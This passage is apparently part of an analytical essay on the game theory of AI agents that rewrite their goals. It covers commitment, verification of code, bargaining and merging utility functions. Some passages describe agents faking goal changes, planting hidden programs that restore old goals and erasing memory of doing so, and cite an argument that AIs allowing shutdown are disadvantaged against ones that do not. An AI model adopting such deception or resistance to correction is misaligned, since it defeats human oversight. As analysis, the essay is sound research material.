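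In these models, any information a player gets about another's preferences is accurate. Pardo (2017), in *A Note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, considers signals that may be wrong. Dekel and colleagues had found that a strict equilibrium (one in which each player would do worse by changing strategy alone) can become unstable even if players see each other's preferences very rarely. Pardo shows that this doesn't happen if the signal is almost uninformative, no matter how often players receive it.

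In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the newcomers recognise each other 90 percent of the time but also mistake 1 percent of selfish players for newcomers. Each time they cooperate by mistake, their payoff falls by 1. When newcomers are rare, nearly everyone they meet is selfish, so they do worse than selfish players unless they make up at least about 0.4 percent of the population. If they can barely tell the two types apart, recognising each other 52 percent of the time and mistaking 48 percent of selfish players for newcomers, they do worse whatever their share of the population. An agent that wants others to believe in its new goal should therefore let them check it reliably, even if only occasionally, rather than give them constant but unreliable evidence.

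Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, conclude from this literature that evolution favours plain self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. A few powerful agents that inspect each other and interact repeatedly would meet neither condition.

### When the reading is noisy or the goal is secret

Suppose Alice has a scanner that misreads the agent's goal one time in a hundred. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, showed that even an error rate this small can remove all the value of the agent's commitment.

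If Alice is certain that the agent has added the penalty, she will blame the scanner for any contrary reading and play Nice anyway. But the agent could then keep its old goal and the reward, and get 10 paperclips instead of 7. If she is certain that the agent has kept its old goal, she will dismiss any sign of a penalty and play Mean, so the agent has no reason to add one. This second case is the only equilibrium in which neither party randomises. In it, the agent gets 4 paperclips, as it would if Alice had no scanner.

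The problem comes more from Alice's certainty about what the agent did than from the noise. If both parties can randomise, another equilibrium exists in which the agent adds the penalty about 98.5 percent of the time. Alice plays Nice when the scanner shows a penalty. When it shows none, she can't tell whether the scanner made an error or the agent left the penalty out, and she plays Nice about half the time. The agent averages about 6.98 paperclips, barely less than 7. As long as Alice has some doubt, she pays attention to the scanner, which gives the agent a reason to add the penalty. A real observer would probably have such doubt, so Bagwell's result seems a poor reason to expect small errors to ruin a commitment.

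Complete secrecy is more damaging. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) studies contracts between owners and managers that rivals can't observe. In the quantity market from the previous section, firm 1's sales bonus helped it only because firm 2 saw the bonus and produced less. If firm 2 can't see the contract, its output won't depend on the contract's terms. Firm 1's owner then wants whatever output maximises profit given firm 2's output, and a manager who cares only about profit will choose it without a bonus.

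Both owners therefore drop their bonuses, and each firm produces 1/3. Each earns 0.111, more than the 0.08 it gets when both offer visible bonuses. When firms compete on price, secrecy instead lowers each firm's earnings from 0.463 to 0.444. Secret goals thus help agents whose visible commitments would lead to a damaging contest, but hurt those whose visible commitments would benefit each other.

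### When deceivers improve too

So far the chance of detecting someone's true preferences has been fixed, but a cheat would gain by lowering it. In Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive evolves together with preferences.

Each individual has a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, $n$. Any level above the lowest reduces the individual's payoff by $k_n$. When two individuals of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one deceives the other with probability $q$. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences, hides its own, and can make the victim believe anything about what it will do. If the deception fails, or the two have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

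Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the lowest ratio, over all higher levels, of what the level costs to its chance of deceiving someone at the bottom:

$$c = \min_{n \ge 2} \frac{k_n}{q(n,1)}$$

Their main result covers games where each player can punish the other by taking an action that keeps the other's payoff below what the efficient outcome gives. Under some technical conditions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when a player gains at most $c$ by defecting unilaterally.

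In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2. Suppose the only useful higher level lowers its owner's payoff by 1.

- If it deceives cooperators 40 percent of the time, $c$ is 2.5. A deceiver averages $4 + 0.4 \times 2 - 1 = 3.8$, less than the cooperators' 4, and cooperation is stable.
- If it deceives them 80 percent of the time, $c$ is only 1.25. A deceiver averages 4.6, and cooperation breaks down.

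When cooperation is stable, everyone is at the lowest level of sophistication, since being more sophisticated takes effort and brings no benefit when everyone does the same thing. When deception takes too little effort, no stable state exists. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population might then alternate between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperates and periods when people of different levels coexist and behave inefficiently.

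The model gives deceivers unusual power, and Heller and Mohlin expect the efficient states to remain stable if deception is weaker. Stability depends much more on the model's other main assumption, that people who aren't deceived see each other's preferences perfectly. If they see them with any probability below 1, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable, no matter how much deception reduces the deceiver's payoff.

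Still, the ratio is useful for thinking about agents that rewrite their goals. For such a change to be credible, faking it must take more resources, per successful deception, than the deceiver would gain by betraying its partner. This condition is easy to meet in small trades. But in an alliance that gives a partner half of everything the two agents own, the deceiver would gain so much from betrayal that a fake would have to take enormous resources or almost always fail.

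### Programs that read each other

Agents made of code seem able to avoid guessing at each other's character, because each could read the other's code. Tennenholtz (2004) formalised this idea in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program receives the text of the others as input before choosing its player's move.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and the players get 4 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played only once.

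The players still care only about their own payoffs. Each has committed to a rule that depends on the other's commitment, whereas a penalty term binds the agent whatever changes the other party has made to itself. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction between conditional and unconditional commitments in its section on commitment.

The rule is fragile, because one extra space in the text makes both programs defect. Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour instead of its exact text. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation contains another, until one cooperates outright after about 20 steps on average. Every program in the chain then copies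 that cooperation. A program that always defects gets only $0.05 \times 6 + 0.95 \times 1 = 1.25$ on average against it.

Both versions assume that the text each program reads is the text that will run. This is the hardest part to establish between independent agents. One participant in the discussion of *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, an online essay on cooperation between AI systems, objected that any source code can be faked, and that more advanced agents will find it harder to prove their values to each other. The essay grants that an agent can't fully understand another agent as powerful and complex as itself.

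Another participant replied that an agent does know the workings of a second agent it creates inside a sealed test environment. Two agents that don't trust each other's code could therefore build a new one together in a place that both can watch, instead of inspecting a finished agent, and gradually hand over their resources to it. The original objector pointed out that cheating is still possible at the end, when both old agents are supposed to shut down at the same moment.

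Even genuine code can reveal little. AI developers have made most of their progress by training large, opaque systems. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that early writers on AI safety often imagined elegant designs with compact goals, which other systems could easily read. An inspector with a complete copy of a large trained system may find no line in it that specifies a utility function. And even if an agent rebuilds itself to be readable, it may have changed its surroundings beforehand, for example by setting up a second machine elsewhere that still pursues the old goal.

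The same essay considers several ways around these problems:

- **A much more powerful verifier.** The agents could jointly fund a system that examines each of them and reports whether its promises are sincere. It may need an enormous advantage, though. People have far more neurons than the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302, and as of 2020 they still could not explain most of what its nervous system does. The verifier might use up more resources than the agents gain from trusting each other.
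- **Chains of trust.** Two agents with similar designs may understand each other, and one of them may share a long history with a third. It can then vouch for each of the others, as long as it is honest itself.
- **Simple devices.** An agent can hand its commitment to an automatic mechanism that is easy to understand from the outside. The other party then has to check only the mechanism and not the agent's whole mind.

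The last of these is close to Schelling's outside penalties, and it gives up some of the flexibility that made changing the goal attractive.

A verifier could also protect the agents' privacy by examining their code and revealing only their utility functions. Without such help, others can still infer what an agent wants from its choices, and the agent would sometimes have to act against its own interests to hide this. If an agent changes its goal, its past behaviour becomes a poorer guide, but others can partly predict the change because they know it was meant to influence them.

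Current methods for checking AI systems' goals fall far short of what these arguments require. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, which evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of the AI company Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk is low. A wary rival would want to be sure of both the methodology and the conclusion.

### Changing back

Even if Alice could read the agent's utility function perfectly, she would learn only what the agent wants now. She acts first and gets her reward later, so the agent would best serve its original goal if she saw the penalty and it then disappeared before her reward was due.

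The agent won't remove the penalty voluntarily, because it now guards the new goal for the same reason it guarded the old one. It would therefore return to the old goal only if it had arranged this before the change, for example by hiding a program that restores the old utility function after a certain time. It could also have erased its memory of doing so. So an agent that sincerely holds the new goal has to search itself for hidden programs, which uses resources it could have put toward paperclips or rewards.

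Suspicion makes promises more expensive too. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability $r$ that the agent will revert before it pays her. A reward worth $R$ is then worth only $(1-r)R$ to her, and this has to be more than the 2 she gets from Mean. At the earlier rate of 0.6 paperclips per unit of reward, the agent has to promise slightly more than

$$\frac{1.2}{1-r}$$

paperclips. That is 1.2 if she trusts it completely and 2.4 if she thinks reversion is as likely as not. At $r = 0.8$ it is 6, which is everything the agent gains when she plays Nice, so the promise is no longer worth making.

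Alice's suspicion doesn't hurt an agent that really will revert half the time, since it gives up 2.4 paperclips only half the time, or 1.2 on average. An agent that has changed for good gives up the full 2.4. The loss therefore falls on agents that have done what Alice wants but can't prove it. This gives agents that change for good a strong reason to choose goals that others can easily verify.

In a long alliance, even a small risk of reversion adds up. If an agent has a 1 percent chance each year of returning to its old goal, the chance that it still has the new one after 69 years is about half. A commitment that is reliable enough for one exchange with Alice may be far too weak for two agents that plan to share resources indefinitely.

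How long a change has to last also depends on how quickly others respond to it. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues simulated pairs of players learning to play repeated games. A selfish learner switches strategies whenever doing so raises its own payoff. A fair-minded learner tries to raise the pair's total payoff when their payoffs are about equal, and to reduce the difference when they aren't. In a prisoner's dilemma where a player who cooperates gives up 1 so that the other gets 2, only about 6 percent of selfish pairs ended up cooperating. When one of the two was fair-minded, most pairs did.

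The fair-minded learner achieves this by first accepting a loss. It cooperates occasionally, then makes its cooperation depend on the other player's behaviour, until even a selfish partner gains by cooperating. McAvoy and colleagues then let the players switch learning rules too. Selfish learning won when players switched rules about as often as they adjusted their strategies, but fair-minded learning displaced it in many of the classic games when they switched more slowly.

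The players in these simulations don't announce their learning rules or read each other's, so the comparison with an agent that displays its new goal is loose. But in both cases, a change helps only after others have adapted to it, and an agent that could drop its new goal before then might never benefit. Software that can easily rewrite itself is therefore at a disadvantage, unless it can make the new goal hard to remove.

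### Why an agent might not want to be completely honest

Being unable to lie can make an agent easier to trust, but it can also hurt the agent. Suppose the agent defends a castle that is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. The agent will learn which, but a potential attacker won't. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who isn't sure raids the surrounding fields. Say the agent loses 100 paperclips if the attacker destroys the castle and 20 if the attacker raids the fields.

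An agent known to lie would call its castle strong whether or not it was, so the attacker ignores what it says and raids the fields. Suppose instead that the agent is known to be unable to lie. If its castle is strong, it says so, and the attacker goes away. If its castle is weak, it can admit this or say nothing, but the attacker will infer from its silence that the castle is weak, because the agent would have spoken up if it were strong.

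| Castle | Loss if the agent can lie | Loss if the agent can't lie |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 0 |
| Weak | 20 | 100 |
| Average | 20 | 50 |

The agent that can't lie can no longer keep a secret either, which makes it 30 paperclips worse off on average. Honesty would be better only if a raid destroyed more than 50 paperclips. With more than two possible strengths, the result is what economists call unravelling. The agent with the strongest castle speaks, so silence now suggests a weaker castle. The agent with the next strongest then speaks too, and so on until only the weakest has nothing to gain by speaking.

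Privacy about goals can unravel in the same way. Once agents can easily show each other their goals, one that declines looks as if it has something to hide. Likewise, if everyone knows that agents can make themselves honest, one that doesn't will attract suspicion it would not have faced before the option existed. Some agents may therefore reveal or change their goals only to avoid looking worse than the rest.

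An agent can be committed to honesty about some things and not others. The penalty in Alice's game applies only to broken promises, so an agent that has it can still lie about its castle. An agent that never lies can also protect itself by adding a visible penalty for saying anything at all about the castle. The attacker then learns nothing from its silence and raids the fields, which brings the average loss back down to 20. But the agent has to add this penalty before it finds out how strong the castle is, because afterwards only an agent with a weak castle would want it.

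## How two agents merge their goals into one

An agent that adds a penalty for breaking promises to its utility function keeps most of its old goal. If A does this, it still wants paperclips and will exploit any gap in its promise to B. This matters little in a single exchange. But two agents that planned to pool everything they own would have to foresee every way one could cheat the other, unless they came to want the same thing.

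Let $P$ be the number of paperclips and $T$ the number of thumbtacks. A's original goal is $P$ and B's is $T$. They can merge these into one utility function,

$$M = wP + (1-w)T$$

where $w$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on A's goal. If $w$ is 1/2, a paperclip counts as much as a thumbtack, and if it is 2/3, a paperclip counts as much as two thumbtacks.

The agents first bargain over $w$. Then they either both replace their utility functions with $M$, or jointly build a successor that has $M$, hand it all their resources and shut down. Either way, each has to check that the other has kept to the deal. After the merger, no remaining agent would want to cheat. If A still exists and secretly makes paperclips where $M$ favours thumbtacks, it does worse by its new utility function.

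### Merging compared with trading

In *trade or merge?*, a message to an early mailing list on advanced AI called SL4, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the managers and employees of the merged company have aims of their own, so someone has to keep supervising them. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs.

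The new AI's only aim would be to maximise the weighted average, so Dai expected merging to be much more attractive to AIs than it is to companies. The founders would need to verify the new AI only once, while building it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

He was less sure about minds that can rewrite themselves but can't build a joint successor. They might need a trusted third party to verify and enforce the change. Once they had merged into two large groups, no third party would be left, so the merging might stop there.

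### What a weighted sum can achieve

In a hypothetical example of what A and B could gain, they own four factory sites between them, and each site can make one product.

| Site | Output if it makes paperclips | Output if it makes thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 10 |
| East | 30 | 20 |
| South | 20 | 30 |
| West | 10 | 40 |

A owns North and West, and B owns East and South. If they work alone, A makes 50 paperclips and B makes 50 thumbtacks. If West instead made thumbtacks for B and East made paperclips for A, A would get 70 paperclips and B would get 70 thumbtacks. They could arrange this by trade, but then each would have to trust the other to deliver.

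An agent with the merged function assigns a site to paperclips whenever $w$ times the site's paperclip output exceeds $(1-w)$ times its thumbtack output. The agent's output therefore depends on $w$ as follows.

| Weight on paperclips | Sites that make paperclips | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | All four | 100 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | North, East, South | 90 | 40 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | North, East | 70 | 70 |
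| 0.2 to 0.4 | North | 40 | 90 |
| Below 0.2 | None | 0 | 100 |

These five outcomes, and the averages the partners can get by tossing a coin between neighbouring ones, make up the Pareto frontier, where neither partner can gain without the other losing. Working alone gets them 50 each, which is well inside the frontier.

In this example, each corner of the frontier has a weight that leads to it. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that the same is true whenever two parties build a machine to act for both of them and can randomise among plans. Each outcome the partners can reach can be plotted as a point on a graph, with paperclips along the bottom and thumbtacks up the side. Because the partners can toss a weighted coin to choose between any two plans, they can also reach, on average, every point on the straight line between the two outcomes. The set of reachable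 points is therefore convex, meaning that it has no dents.

Because the set has no dents, each point on the frontier, its upper right edge, has a straight line through it that leaves the whole set on or below the line. The line's equation is $wP + (1-w)T = c$ for some weight $w$ and some number $c$. Every reachable point gives a weighted sum of at most $c$, and the frontier point gives exactly $c$, so it maximises the sum. For the outcome with 70 of each, $w = 1/2$ works. The weighted sum there is 70, compared with 65 at the two neighbouring corners and 50 at the ends.

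In a classic related result from ethics, Harsanyi (1955) showed in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if a few postulates hold. The main postulates are that individuals and society all rank risky prospects by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects if every individual is.

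The frontier argument shows that if A and B merge and have the same beliefs about the world, a weighted sum of their utility functions can do as well for them as any other arrangement. It doesn't show that they have to merge. A perfectly enforced contract could also give them 70 each, and an outsider would see the same factories making the same things.

The weight is also more like an exchange rate than a share of the output, and what each partner gets at a given weight depends on circumstances. Suppose A and B merge with $w = 1/2$, knowing that a discovery will soon make one of the two products five times easier to make at every site, and that either product is equally likely to be the one. The merged agent will then switch all four sites to the favoured product, making 500 of it and none of the other, so each original goal gets 250 on average. If the partners had instead fixed the division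 of sites in advance, the favoured goal would get 350 and the other 70, for an average of 210.

The merger is therefore the better deal by both original goals, even though one of them is certain to end up with nothing. If the agent that started with the losing goal still had it at that point, it would want to leave.

### Flat frontiers and the coin

The merged agent made both products at the outset because the sites differed. Suppose instead that A and B have only 100 pieces of steel, each of which can become one paperclip or one thumbtack. The frontier is the straight line $P + T = 100$. The merged agent makes only paperclips if the weight on paperclips is above 1/2, and only thumbtacks if it is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2 it is indifferent between all the possible splits, and the smallest consideration could decide which one it picks, so no weight reliably gives the partners an even split.

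If the agents valued each extra paperclip or thumbtack less than the one before, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities would divide the steel between the two products. But an agent with a simple fixed goal values the millionth paperclip as much as the first. So for A and B, any curve in the frontier must come from differences in how well their resources suit making each product.

Dai noticed a problem of this kind two months after his first message. In Dai (2008), *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if, for example, they fought a ruinous war or each converted half the universe.

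Suppose a merged agent could reach the paperclip goal with probability 0.90 or the staple goal with probability 0.91. If it weights the two goals equally, it will pursue only staples. The paperclip AI can predict this, so it will refuse to merge. A fair coin toss between the goals would give the AIs chances of 0.45 and 0.455, which both might well prefer to a war. But an agent that maximises expected utility can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes, because the toss is only worth their average. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into an "irrational" one, and that the standard notion of rationality was too narrow for agents that represent groups.

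A simpler answer is to toss the coin before the merged agent exists. The two AIs give up control of their resources, toss a coin they both trust, and build a successor that maximises only paperclips or only staples, depending on the result. Either way, the successor is an ordinary maximiser. More generally, the partners can bargain over a probability distribution for $w$ and draw the weight from it. They need the coin only where the frontier is flat, since a fixed weight is enough elsewhere.

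Whoever loses the toss will want to withdraw, because it gets nothing by honouring the deal and may do better by fighting if it still has its old goal and some of its old resources. The partners therefore have to make the deal irreversible before they learn the result. Two agents that rewrite themselves could toss the coin, leave it covered, and adopt a utility function that counts paperclips if the coin shows heads and thumbtacks if it shows tails. After they look, neither wants to withdraw, because both want whichever product won. The order matters because an agent that adopted this function before the toss would want to rig the coin in favour of the product that is easier to make.

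### How the partners settle the weight

The frontier contains many outcomes, including ones that give a partner nothing, and the partners have to choose among them. What they can each expect depends on the disagreement point, meaning what they get if the talks fail. If A would get $d_A$ and B would get $d_B$, the standard solution is the outcome that maximises the product of their gains:

$$(P - d_A)(T - d_B)$$

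With the four sites, the disagreement point is 50 and 50, and the product of the two agents' gains over that point is highest at 70 of each, where it equals 400. Any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 leads there. B would refuse a weight of 0.7 because it would get only 40 thumbtacks, fewer than the 50 it can make alone.

An agent that chooses its own utility function can't change the formula's outcome just by rescaling that function. If B starts counting every thumbtack as ten points, all the products become ten times larger and the same outcome still wins. If the partners had agreed to add their scores with equal weight instead, B's new scale would have turned every site over to thumbtacks. Nash, who proposed the solution in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), assumed that the bargainers are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each fully knows the other's preferences.

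A party may also be able to change the disagreement point. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to include threats. In the first stage of his model, each side independently chooses what it will do if they fail to agree. In the second, they get the bargaining solution for the disagreement point that these threats create. Each side therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the final bargain, and if they reach agreement, neither carries it out.

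The 100 pieces of steel make the arithmetic simple. On this frontier, the bargaining solution gives A an average of

$$\frac{100 + d_A - d_B}{2}$$

paperclips, as long as this is between 0 and 100. Suppose a fight over the steel would leave each side with 30. They then toss a fair coin, and each gets 50 on average. But suppose A can threaten a more destructive fight that would leave it with 20 and B with nothing. A's average rises to 60, so the partners toss a coin that favours paperclips by 60 to 40. The threat would lower A's fallback by 10 and B's by 30, and A gains half the difference. If B's only threat would lower A's fallback by 10 and its own by 20, B does better by not making it.

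A similar threat has a similar effect with the four sites. If the threat would leave A with 40 and B with nothing, the solution moves to about 78 paperclips and 57.5 thumbtacks. The weight on paperclips becomes 0.6. At that weight, the merged agent is indifferent to what South makes, and the partners choose at random, with a 5 in 12 chance of paperclips.

An agent therefore gets less weight if others can easily harm its goal. A goal that counts only good things is partly protected, because B can't have fewer than zero thumbtacks. But suppose B also loses a point for every rusty thumbtack, and A could make 100 rusty ones and still make 20 paperclips. B's fallback is now −100. The formula would give A 110 paperclips, more than the steel can produce, so A gets all 100 and B gets no thumbtacks. B agrees because a score of 0 is better than −100.

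These results depend on B believing threats that A would rather not carry out. A taste for revenge could make A's threat credible, as it did with Alice, but Nash's model assumes that both sides are bound by what they choose. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, avoid much of that assumption. In their model, two players affect each other's payoffs in every period while they bargain, and there is a small chance that either is a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy. A player can secure almost exactly the payoff predicted by Nash's threat model by imitating a stubborn type who always demands that payoff and takes the threat action from Nash's model until the other side accepts.

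In this version, the harm happens during the talks, when it puts pressure on the other side, rather than after they fail. That may be why Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, consider enforcing threats much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's original setting. Two powerful agents that share a world for a long time before merging would be in a repeated game of this kind, so the weights in their merged utility function would probably depend partly on how much damage each could do to the other.

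With three or more partners, subgroups can make threats too. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend Nash's approach to this case. They require any threat by a subgroup to be a solution of that subgroup's own bargaining problem, given what the groups within it could threaten.

Bargainers also have reasons to misrepresent themselves. Critch notes that a party may exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, or how much the machine's decisions matter to it. Inspecting each other's code would expose a lie, but not a real change of goal made for the same purpose. Before the talks, B could adopt a utility function under which any deal with fewer than 60 thumbtacks is worthless. B would really have this goal, so A would have to respect it or do without a merger. To prevent this, A could insist on bargaining over the goals they each had earlier, but it would have to infer B's earlier goals from B's history.

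### Partners with different beliefs

So far A and B have agreed about how the world works. If they disagree, a merged agent with a fixed weight can leave both of them worse off than they need to be. Critch shows this with an example in which a robot will either give a cake to one of its two owners or split it in half between them. Each owner gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. One owner is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, the other is 90 percent sure that it will look green, and each knows what the other believes.

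Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to the first owner if it looks red and to the second if it looks green. Each owner expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, more than the 20 from a guaranteed half. A robot that maximises a sum with a fixed weight can't do this. If the weight on the first owner is between 1/3 and 2/3, it always splits the cake. Above 2/3, the first owner gets everything, and below 1/3, the second does. The colour could matter only for breaking ties at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, and even then one owner expects no more than 20.

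Critch's solution changes the merged function in two ways. The robot uses each owner's own beliefs to judge how well a plan serves that owner's goal. It also multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what the robot has observed. After observations $o$, the weights are in the ratio

$$w_1\,\mathbb{P}_1(o) \;:\; w_2\,\mathbb{P}_2(o)$$

If the owners start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. The first owner's share is then above 2/3, so the robot gives that owner the cake. Critch proves that every Pareto optimal plan must follow this pattern. If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the fixed sum from before is correct.

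The weights on the two agents' goals can shift drastically. If A gives a probability of 0.6 to what the merged agent observes each day and B gives it 0.4, equal starting weights become about 98 to 2 after ten days. The merged agent then works almost entirely for A. B agreed to this arrangement because it expected to be the better forecaster.

Another example from Dai's second message shows what happens if the partners average their beliefs instead. Two AIs find a safe whose contents each values at 3. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which either AI could use elsewhere for a value of 2. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own. A merged agent with averaged beliefs gives each combination a probability of 0.45. It expects only 1.35 from a try, which is less than 2, so it leaves the safe shut. The AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.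 Under Critch's rule they could merge, because the merged agent could try both combinations and give the contents to the partner whose guess was right, so each partner would again expect 2.7.

These gains are partly an illusion, since the partners can't both be right. In the cake example, if red and green are equally likely, the bet gives each owner 15 on average, while splitting gives each 20. Critch assumes that the owners have already heard each other's views and still disagree. If they disagree only because they have seen different evidence, they should exchange it first. Critch suggests that one party might give up some weight in return for information.

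The loser may also withdraw, as with the coin. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a later version of the work, suggests that negotiators might reach agreement more easily if they openly treated contracts as bets, provided they remained willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Withdrawal shouldn't be a problem if A and B have actually adopted the shifting function as their own goal, but it would be for human owners, who keep their own goals while a machine acts for them.

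### Would AIs merge in practice?

Dai returned to the subject in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. He thought AIs would probably coordinate much more easily than people do, and on a larger scale, for example by merging their utility functions.

The first was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots as long as the robots used the same laws to keep peace among themselves and protect human property. Dai pointed out that robots that can merge don't need laws among themselves, so trying to protect people by preserving today's legal institutions would probably be futile. The second was that an AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a large advantage, this kind of safety would put an AI at a disadvantage.

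Both conclusions depend on merging being easy, which is doubtful for large trained systems that may contain no explicit utility function. But the AIs might not need to write their goals down. They could try to isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, then train a new system on a weighted average of the two outputs. To bargain over the weights in that average, they would probably still have to understand which outcomes those parts rate highly. The method also fails if the goals are too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate.

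Dai replied that AIs with separable goals might be nearly as intelligent as those without, and would then outcompete them because they could merge. That is possible, but if a separable goal makes a system much less capable, the advantage of merging would have to outweigh that loss.

Partners might not want a single maximiser even if they could build one, because a weighted sum has no term that protects each partner separately. In the case of the discovery, the merged agent abandoned one product entirely. Maximising $P \times T$ instead would have kept the original division of sites and guaranteed each goal at least 70, but the partners would have averaged 210 instead of 250. Agents that care only about averages should choose the weighted sum if they trust the merger completely. If they suspect that a disappointed partner might break away, or that their forecasts have missed something important,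 giving up 40 on average for the guarantee may be worthwhile.

Partners that can't verify each other's goals may prefer a procedure that works without trust, such as the rule for sharing a cake in which one cuts and the other chooses. If A divides the four sites into two bundles and knows nothing about B's goal, its safest division is to pair North with West and East with South, since it can make 50 paperclips with either bundle. B can make 50 thumbtacks with either. Each gets 20 less than it would by merging, but B gains nothing by lying about its goal, and A is sure to get at least 50. If A knows what B wants, it can pair North with East and South with West instead. B then takes South and West, and both get 70.

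People make similar choices. A married couple might waste less if one of them made every decision and took full account of the other's wishes, but few people would trust a partner with that much power. Democracies likewise tolerate much inefficiency to avoid giving anyone complete control. A coalition of AIs that reasoned this way would act less like one maximiser and more like a government with several parties. It would reach the frontier less often but depend less on a perfect check when merging.

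The difficulty of merging may therefore depend mostly on how clearly each party can state its goal. Companies can roughly state theirs as making money for shareholders, and they merge often. Royal marriages could unite kingdoms partly because the interests of two families were much simpler than those of two populations. If coalitions of AIs turn out to be powerful, agents with complicated goals will have a reason to simplify those goals to join, perhaps before they understand what they would be giving up.

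## A stronger third party threatens the merged agents

Agents that simplify their goals to join a coalition may not notice what they have given up until an outsider makes a demand. In a thought experiment from the work on self-altering agents that introduced Alice, A and B form an alliance and adopt a merged utility function that gives paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight, so that they can trust each other. They expect the universe to end up with more of both than it would have otherwise.

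A and B then unexpectedly meet C, which is more powerful than they are. C also cares only about these two products, but it loves thumbtacks and desperately wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It credibly threatens to go to war unless A and B adopt its goal. A and B agree because the three of them could make far more thumbtacks together than they would if they fought, enough to outweigh the loss of every paperclip.

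A now works to eliminate the one thing it first wanted, so it has failed as badly as it could by its original goal. It agreed to both changes voluntarily, and each was an improvement by the utility function it had at the time.

### Why the alliance gives in

The thought experiment has no numbers, but some invented ones make it easier to analyse.

| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score with equal weights |
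|---|---|---|---|
| A and B stay apart | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| They merge and C never appears | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| They merge and fight C | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| They merge and submit to C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Once C has made its threat, the merged agents have to choose between war, which scores 30 under their merged goal, and submitting by adopting C's goal, which scores 50. Both therefore prefer to submit. Under A's original goal, war scores 30 and submission scores 0, so A would have fought if it had never merged.

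More generally, let war lead to $P_W$ paperclips and $T_W$ thumbtacks, and submission to $P_S$ and $T_S$. If the weight on paperclips is $w$, the merged agents submit when

$$wP_S + (1-w)T_S > wP_W + (1-w)T_W$$

which, if submission means fewer paperclips and more thumbtacks than war, is the same as

$$w < \frac{T_S - T_W}{(T_S - T_W) + (P_W - P_S)}$$

Here submission adds 70 thumbtacks and removes 30 paperclips, so they submit if $w$ is below 70/100, or 0.7. At a weight of 0.8, war would still score 30 but submission would score only 20, so they would refuse.

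A could therefore protect itself by insisting on a weight above 0.7 for paperclips, but B has little reason to accept that, and it would expose B to the opposite danger. If C loved paperclips and hated thumbtacks, submission would lead to 100 paperclips and no thumbtacks. The alliance would refuse only if the weight on paperclips were below 0.3, so no single weight protects both partners.

It isn't obvious that A should want protection, though. Suppose A knows that a third party will threaten the alliance, but thinks it equally likely to hate either product. An alliance that always submits then gives A 100 paperclips half the time and none otherwise, an average of 50, while one that always fights gives it 30. A should prefer the alliance that submits unless it thinks the chance that the third party will hate paperclips is above 70 percent. At even odds, A was right to accept the risk, even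 if it ends up with nothing. The merger looks like a mistake only if A had reason to expect the third party to hate paperclips in particular.

### The same threat against a contract

Suppose A and B had instead kept their original goals and signed an enforceable contract to pool their factories and divide the output. Without C, they would still get 60 each. When C arrives, B is willing to submit, since it would get 100 thumbtacks. A refuses, and would do so even if B changed sides and A got only 10 paperclips by fighting alone, because submitting would get it none.

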